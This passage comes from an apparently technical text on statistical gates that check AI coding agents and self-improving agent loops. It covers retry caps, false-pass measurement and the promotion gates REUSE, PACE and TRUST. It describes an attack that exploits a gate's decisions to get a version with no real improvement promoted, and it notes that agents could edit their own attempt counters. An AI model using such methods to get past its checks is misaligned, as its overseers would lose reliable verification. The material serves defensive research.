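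*when to use quantilization* adds that a quantilizer is worth using only if some fairly common actions score well above average. If the score hardly varies, selecting by it risks hidden losses for almost no gain, so copying is better. For the coding agent, copying means releasing its first patch without any selection.

### Measuring the false-pass rate first

The cost rule depends on how often wrong outputs pass, and developers can measure this before they allow any retries. They have the generator produce one output for each of many tasks, use a trusted reference such as hidden tests or expert review to find the wrong ones, and count how many of those pass the gate. Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, calculate that it takes about 59 wrong outputs, each from a different task and none of them passing, to show that the false-pass rate is at most 5%. If the rate were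 5%, the chance of seeing no false pass would be

0.95⁵⁹ = 4.8%,

which is just under the usual 5% cut-off. With 58 tasks it would be 5.1%. A single false pass raises the number of tasks needed to 93, and showing a rate below 1% takes 299 tasks with no false passes. A good generator makes the test more laborious, because if only 10% of its outputs are wrong, finding 59 of them takes about 590 tasks.

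The outputs must come from different tasks because a gate tends to repeat its mistakes on the same task. Wang and Qi tested a language-model judge on four runs each of 20 customer-service tasks. The judge wrongly passed four runs, all of the same task. The false-pass rate could be as high as 20% when counted by run, or about 37% when counted by task.

A gate that passes the 59-task test may still be too lenient for some purposes. If 10% of patches are correct and always pass, a 5% false-pass rate means 31% of released patches are wrong. The false-pass rate is also an average over tasks, so it could be much higher on hard bugs. Testing on 59 tasks also provides almost no information about one-in-a-million harms.

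A measurement of a gate's strength applies only to that particular gate and generator. Wang and Qi treat the strength as unmeasured after any change to the gate's model or settings, and results from their platform support this. One of the platform's gates was meant to lower a training set's score when a few tasks dominated the data. It returned 0.25 in all 40 runs, however unbalanced the data, and never reported an error. Larger judge models given the same inputs did respond to the imbalance. Deleting the property the gate is supposed to judge and seeing whether its scores change would have exposed the fault. Rewriting the instruction as an explicit limit, with a score of at most 0.10 if one task supplied more than half of the data, fixed the problem in all 30 runs on matched inputs.

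### When the attempts run out

Once a request has used up its attempts, the system can refuse it, pass it to a person or change the task. Releasing the last failed output would defeat the purpose of the gate. *RegenHarness* (2026), a control system for robots, chooses its response according to the type of failure. If the robot can't find an object, it looks again and then changes its viewpoint. If it makes no progress, it revises its plan and then switches to another skill. After an unsafe action, it stops and hands over to a person. Each recovery action has its own limit and also counts towards a total limit. When either limit is reached, the system must escalate or stop.

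For the coding agent, changing the task might mean asking for a test that reproduces the bug instead of a patch that fixes it. The new task has different chances of correct and false passes, so the developer must apply the cost rule again. The limit for rare harm should carry over, because an attempt at the new task could still delete the same user's data. A person who takes over should see the failed attempts, since repeated failure can also mean the gate is rejecting correct work.

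*RegenHarness* records the failure, the earlier attempts, the evidence and the remaining budget before it plans another action, so it can block a repeat of a failed action when there is no new evidence. A coding agent's log should also identify the versions of the generator and the gate, and whether each attempt was a new patch or a rerun of an old one. Without those details, nobody can later estimate the pass rate or tell a lucky rerun from a fresh success. Wang and Qi's platform logs a rejection, where a proposed change is worse than what it would replace, separately from a refusal, where the system can't safely decide without a person. The log states what was missing so that the request doesn't wait unnoticed.

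The cap has to apply to the original request. With a cap of five attempts per session, a developer who restarts the agent three times for the same bug gets 20 attempts. Restarting can be sensible because it clears failed attempts from the agent's context, but it shouldn't reset the counter. Neither should rewording the request or running several agents on it in parallel. The counter also has to be stored where the agent can't edit it.

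Splitting a request into steps also multiplies the attempts. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives the example of a task with 100 steps and up to 12 attempts per step. The task may use 1,200 attempts, although the expected number is below 200 because most steps pass quickly. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful pass, 1,200 attempts allow a risk of 0.12%, which is twelve times the tolerance of 0.01%. Even 200 attempts would allow twice the tolerance. Capping attempts across the whole task avoids this, but only for harms that arise within a single step.

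### Three caps for the same bugs

The rules give very different answers for the 1,000 easy and hard bugs. For rare harm, suppose again that q is one in a million and t is one in ten thousand. For divergence, suppose the limit is 2 nats, which requires a pass rate of at least 14%. Easy bugs meet this requirement with a pass rate of 51%, but hard bugs, at 6%, don't. A developer who can't tell them apart in advance could stop after three failures, when the bug has a 64% chance of being hard.

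| Rule | Cap | Correct patches released | Wrong patches released | Bugs still open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rare harm | 100 | 818 | 182 | 0 |
| Cost equal to benefit | 6 | 784 | 67 | 149 |
| Cost four times benefit | 4 | 746 | 51 | 202 |
| Divergence of at most 2 nats | 3 | 698 | 42 | 260 |

The rare-harm cap hardly matters here, because even unlimited retrying would take only 4.9 attempts per bug on average. It also does nothing about ordinary mistakes. If a wrong patch does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, a cap of four attempts yields a net benefit equal to 541 correct patches, while a cap of 100 yields 90. A developer who cares about both kinds of harm should calculate both caps and use the smaller. Usually that will be the cap for ordinary mistakes, but if one patch in 20,000 deleted user data and passed, the rare-harm rule would allow only two attempts.

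The divergence cap is the strictest rule in this case only because it was set at 2 nats. At 3 nats, the lowest acceptable pass rate would be 5%, and the rule would allow unlimited retries even on hard bugs, where five in six passes are false. When the gate's error rates are known, as they are here, the cost rule is the better guide.

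## Limiting how often a gate can be reused

The caps in the last section apply to a single request. A developer needs a different limit for a gate that decides which version of the coding agent handles every later request. Suppose the developer keeps revising the agent's instructions and tools, and compares each new version with the current one on the same 2,000 test tasks. A version that passes the gate replaces the current one. This is a *promotion*, and it is false if the new version is no better than the old one on tasks of that type in general. A false promotion affects every request until somebody reverses it.

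The simplest rule promotes any new version that scores higher than the current one. Suppose that each new version is truly one percentage point worse than the current one, and that the two get different results on 10% of tasks. On a fresh set of 2,000 tasks, the worse version still scores higher about 7% of the time. Over 100 rounds, the gate would promote about seven worse versions and log each as an improvement, leaving the agent about seven points worse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) derives this drift in general form. Sun and colleagues point out that in real loops, the winner's curse and adaptive search add further false promotions.

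The Bonferroni correction, the usual adjustment for repeated testing, divides the acceptable error by the number of tests. With 200 rounds and eight candidates per round, a 5% error level allows each test an error rate of 0.05/1,600, or one in 32,000. But the developer has to know the number of tests in advance. If the run lasts 400 rounds instead of 200, the chance of a false promotion can reach 10%, and planning for 10,000 rounds makes every test needlessly strict.

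*PACE* (Shawn, 2026) makes the same objection to schedules that spread the allowed error over the rounds, but some schedules avoid it. If round t gets a share of 1/[t(t + 1)] of the allowed error, the shares are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, and they add up to no more than 1 however long the run lasts. Such a schedule still doesn't solve the problem of candidates that depend on earlier verdicts, because an ordinary test is valid only if nobody used the test tasks to choose the candidate.

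### An allowance for every possible history

REUSE, the gate that Sun and colleagues designed, returns only its decision on whether to promote a candidate. The developer may use any other data, but those decisions are the only information they get about the test set.

With one candidate per round, only four histories are possible before round three: the gate has promoted both earlier candidates, neither, only the first or only the second. As in the earlier counting argument, each history determines the candidate in round three, so an ordinary test of that candidate is valid. REUSE sets aside part of the allowed error for each history, so its guarantee holds whichever one occurs.

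For an overall error level α and K candidates per round, each comparison in round t after p promotions gets an allowance of

δ = α / [t(t + 1) · (p + 1)(p + 2) · C(t − 1, p) · K^(p+1)].

Here C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to place p promotions among the earlier rounds. Multiplying this by K^p gives the number of possible histories, and the remaining K covers the candidates in the current round. The other two factors spread the error over rounds and over numbers of promotions. The allowances add up to at most α, so with probability at least 1 − α, every promotion in the run is a real improvement.

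With α = 0.05 and one candidate per round, the allowance in round 1 is 0.05/(2 × 2) = 0.0125. In round 10, after two promotions, it is 0.05/(110 × 12 × 36), or about one in a million.

REUSE counts only the tasks where one version succeeds and the other fails. If the versions were equally good, each would win about half of these, so the gate calculates how often coin tosses would produce a lead at least as large as the observed one. This test uses half of the allowance, and a lower bound on the size of the gain uses the other half. If the versions differ on 200 of the 2,000 tasks, the new one must win at least 119 of them in round 1 and at least 135 in round 10 after two promotions.

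For n tasks and a share d on which the versions differ, Sun and colleagues approximate the smallest detectable gain as

√(2d · ln(2/δ) / n).

Versions with a true gain well above this usually pass, and those well below it usually fail. The table gives the results for 2,000 tasks and 10% disagreement.

| Round | Earlier promotions | Candidates per round | Allowance per comparison | Smallest detectable gain |
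| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 in 80 | 2.3 points |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 in 8,000 | 3.1 points |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 950,000 | 3.8 points |
| 10 | 2 | 8 | 1 in 490 million | 4.5 points |
| 200 | 3 | 1 | 1 in 21 trillion | 5.6 points |

Sun and colleagues also prove that, for a broad class of gates, the standard has to rise at roughly this rate. Their proof uses an attack that needs only the gate's decisions. Each candidate combines a tiny real improvement with a random change that helps on some tasks and hurts equally on others. The gate promotes the candidates whose random changes suit its tasks. After enough promotions, the attacker submits a version that doubles all the successful random changes and adds no real improvement. If the standard has risen too slowly, the gate will almost certainly promote this version. The proof uses graded scores and a slightly different test from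 REUSE's, so it doesn't show that REUSE's exact schedule is the best possible.

### The forest-cover experiment

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on Covertype, a public dataset for predicting which trees grow on a plot of land. In each of 200 rounds, a small Qwen model proposed up to eight changes to a program that learns to classify the plots. The researchers ran each rule 30 times and used 50,000 separate examples to judge whether each promotion was a real improvement. The results below are for a test set of 2,000 examples.

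| Promotion rule | Promotions per run | False promotions, all runs | Final true gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest measured gain | 13.0 | 75 of 390 | 7.04 points |
| Highest measured gain, revising any of the top four versions | 14.3 | 89 of 429 | 6.72 points |
| A 5% test for each candidate | 6.4 | 4 of 193 | 6.45 points |
| 5% divided by 1,600 tests | 1.3 | 0 of 38 | 2.35 points |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 of 97 | 7.02 points |

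REUSE cut the share of false promotions from as much as 20.7% to zero, and its final gain was almost the same as the best rule's. With 10,000 test examples, it again made no false promotions and gained 7.19 points, matching the rule that chose the highest measured gain.

Much of REUSE's advantage over the divided 5% test came from using the test set less often. It first screened candidates on 20,000 development examples and sent only the promising ones to the gate, about four per run. When Sun and colleagues instead had REUSE test a candidate on the 2,000 test examples in every round, it made only one promotion per run, fewer than the divided test. Screening matters because, in the example above, a fourth test after three promotions can detect a gain of 3.1 points, while a two-hundredth test can detect only gains of at least 5.6.

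Thirty runs without a false promotion are too few to confirm the 5% guarantee, because that result would be unsurprising even if as many as about 10% of runs contained one. The proof is a better reason to trust the guarantee. The divided test also made no false promotions, although its guarantee doesn't cover candidates that depend on earlier results. The false promotions under the highest-gain rule were mild, each losing at most 0.9 points. REUSE's guaranteed lower bound on progress was very conservative, averaging 0.74 points in ten further runs where the true gain averaged 6.38. Sun and colleagues have not yet tested REUSE on coding agents.

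### Betting on each comparison

PACE, Shawn's gate, treats each comparison as a betting game and can stop at any time. It starts with one unit of imaginary money and runs the two versions on one task after another, counting only tasks where one version succeeds and the other fails. On each of these, it bets half of the money on the new version, so a win multiplies the money by 1.5 and a loss halves it. The gate promotes the new version once the money reaches 20 units, which takes at least eight wins, and rejects it if the tasks run out first.

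If the new version is no better, the bets are at best fair. In a fair game, the chance of ever turning one unit into 20 is at most one in 20, or 5%. The gate can therefore check the total after every task without raising the chance of a false pass above 5%.

With the fixed stake, however, the money shrinks in the long run unless the new version wins more than 63% of the tasks on which the two differ. If they differ on 10% of tasks, the new version needs a true gain of more than 2.6 percentage points. A version with a smaller gain can pass only through early luck, and adding tasks won't help it. With a smaller stake, the test would detect smaller gains but take longer to confirm large ones.

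Shawn tested PACE on small Qwen models that revised their own prompts, using 40 problems for the gate and 120 others to check its decisions. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so exactly one large improvement was available. Accepting every change that showed a measured gain led to three or more changes per run, of which 30–42% were false. PACE made only the one real improvement and used about 18% fewer evaluations. When the instruction was less harmful and removing it was worth 18 points, PACE gained 14 points on average.

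In a second experiment, no large improvement was available and the models' answers varied from run to run. Accepting every change that raised the score led to 13–21 changes per run, 72–100% of which were false improvements, and the weakest model lost 4.9 points. PACE accepted less than one change per run. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of problems did about as well as PACE in both experiments, so most of the benefit came from requiring statistical evidence, not from PACE's betting method.

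PACE's 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, so 200 useless candidates could lead to ten false promotions on average. The limit also assumes that the tasks are new to the candidate, and Shawn offers only experimental evidence that reusing them does little harm. Sun and colleagues' results are reassuring on this point. They tested each candidate at a 5% limit, much as PACE does but without the betting, which would have allowed up to 80 false promotions per run. The test made four in total across 30 runs. Real proposals seem to exploit a test set much less effectively than a deliberate attack does.

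### Limiting the share of bad promotions

A gate that tries to avoid every false promotion can be too strict when the test set is small. With 200 tasks instead of 2,000, the smallest gain REUSE could detect in round 1 of the example would be 7.1 points. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) introduces a gate called TRUST, which instead limits the expected share of promotions that lower the true score by at least a set tolerance.

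In their experiments, the limit was 30% and the tolerance was 10 points, over 30 rounds. If the 30% is divided equally, each round uses one percentage point. TRUST multiplies that point by one plus the number of promotions so far to get the error level for the next test, so the level is 1% at the start and 5% after four promotions. Unlike REUSE's standard, which rises with each promotion, TRUST's falls, because one more mistake changes the share less when there are more promotions in total.

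A language model can also assign more of the budget to candidates that look promising. The guarantee holds even if the model chooses badly, because TRUST fixes each candidate's error level before testing it. TRUST then collects evidence by betting, much as PACE does.

TRUST draws its tasks from a fixed pool and returns them after each round. To allow for reuse, it requires stronger evidence from tasks it has used before, and a parameter called β sets how much stronger. At the β used in the main experiments, the proof assumes that a version that is truly 10 points worse still measures at least eight points worse, on average, on reused tasks. Gao and colleagues offer no way to estimate the right β from data. In one test, the share of promotions that weren't improvements was 23% with no correction and zero with three times the usual correction.

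The experiments compared TRUST with other gates on question answering, reading comprehension and programming, using two language models and five runs for each pairing of task and model. The table averages the results over the six pairings. SGM-H is an older gate that limits the chance of any false promotion in a run.

| Gate | Promotions that weren't improvements | Real improvements promoted | Final true gain |
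| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any measured gain | 45.6% | 51% | 23.6 points |
| PACE | 1.1% | 8% | 22.4 points |
| TRUST | 2.8% | 14% | 24.8 points |
| SGM-H | 0% | 0.6% | 2.8 points |

TRUST did far better than its guarantee required, but the guarantee is weak, because promoting a version that loses nine points doesn't count as a bad promotion. TRUST's lead in final gain is also small compared with the variation between runs, and promoting any version with a measured gain did better than TRUST in two of the six combinations.

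### Do stricter gates produce better systems?

Hu and Tang argue that the error levels of these tests mean little in a real loop. The 5% level of PACE, or of an ordinary paired test, holds for one candidate chosen in advance and tested on fresh tasks. Picking the best of several candidates or reusing tasks breaks these conditions. They therefore judge a rule by how much its decisions improve performance on 600 tasks that the loop never uses.

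The design and hypotheses of the main experiment were written down before it started. Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for sorting questions, classifying bank customers' messages or solving school maths problems. Each rule was run eight times in each of four settings. No stricter rule reliably beat promoting every candidate with a measured gain. With 16 tasks in the gate, an ordinary 5% test ended 7.4 and 12.3 points behind that baseline in the two question-sorting settings. A rule that chose a candidate on half of the tasks and confirmed it on the other half ended 1.6 points behind on average, although that difference could be due to chance.

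One reason is that 16 tasks can't provide much evidence. A new version needs at least five wins and no losses to pass the 5% test, so the gate rejects many real improvements. Hu and Tang suggest another reason, which they call lock-in. A version promoted partly by luck has an inflated score on the gate's tasks. Later candidates that don't share its luck have to beat that inflated score, so reuse can make even the simplest rule stricter. Drawing new tasks each round removes this effect, but didn't raise the final gain in the one setting where they tried it.

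The main experiment didn't include PACE, REUSE or TRUST, and it tested the stricter rules only with small task sets. Even so, its results agree with the other results more than the dispute suggests. In the forest-cover experiment, promoting the highest measured gain did as well as REUSE by the end. TRUST beat promoting any gain by an average of 1.2 points. Stricter gates clearly reduce false promotions, but there is little evidence that they usually produce a much better final system. They are most useful when a promotion is expensive or hard to reverse.

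In Hu and Tang's strongest result, the loop's final reported score exceeded true accuracy by 13–20 points after selection on 16 tasks, compared with 1–5 points after selection on 256. In the bank-message setting, scores on 16 tasks rose by 12.5 points while true accuracy hardly changed. They correct for this by scoring the first and last versions on 64 tasks that the gate never uses. This removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still as large as many real gains, so confirming a gain of a few points would take a few hundred tasks.

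| Rule | Guarantee | Feedback it allows | Improvements missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any measured gain | None | Anything | Fewest; promoted 51% of real improvements in TRUST's tests |
| 5% divided by the number of tests | At most a 5% chance of any false promotion | None from the test set | Many; gained 2.35 points where REUSE gained 7.02 |
| REUSE | At most a 5% chance of any false promotion, even with reuse | Decisions only | Small gains, and larger ones as rounds and promotions add up |
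| PACE | At most a 5% chance of promoting each useless candidate | None from the tasks in the next test | Promoted 8% of real improvements in TRUST's tests |
| TRUST | An expected share of at most 30% of promotions losing 10 points or more | Past results, if β covers the resulting bias | Promoted 14% of real improvements in its own tests |

### When to replace the test set

A test set is no longer useful once the smallest gain it can detect is larger than the gains the developer expects. If the developer in the REUSE example expects improvements of about three points, the 2,000 tasks last for nine rounds when the gate promotes nothing, but only up to round three after any promotion. A developer can calculate this before the run starts and arrange for new tasks in time.

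Pooling new tasks into one reused set is sometimes better than using a fresh set each round. Using 2,000 fresh tasks per round removes the need to allow for different histories, which lowers the smallest detectable gain in round 10 from 3.8 points to 2.9. If all 20,000 tasks are available at the start, reusing the full set in every round lowers it to 1.2 points. Pooling takes ten times as many task runs per round, so fresh sets make more sense when running the agent is expensive or new tasks arrive gradually.

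The counts of rounds and promotions restart with each new set, but a single error budget should cover all the sets. If five sets each allow a 5% chance of a false promotion, the chance of at least one could be as high as 25%. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that adding up the error limits for each step gives a limit for the whole run, even if later steps depend on earlier ones. The paper's own gate requires gains on tasks the current agent fails and limits changes on tasks it already handles. Every promotion changes which tasks belong in each group, so the gate needs new reference data each time. The paper also finds that validation can require more testing as an agent approaches a perfect score, because the remaining gains are smaller. By REUSE's formula, detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many tasks if the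 disagreement rate stays the same.

The developer should retire a test set immediately after certain events, even if some of its budget remains. If the developer reads the failed tasks and revises the agent to fix them, REUSE's guarantee no longer applies, because it assumes that the gate reveals only its decisions. The same is true if the tasks end up in the agent's training data. A set can also become outdated when users start asking for different kinds of work. Lu therefore requires a separate allowance for the difference between test tasks and real use, and evidence from outside the test must support its size. The developer can still use a retired set as development data, to screen candidates before they reach the new gate.
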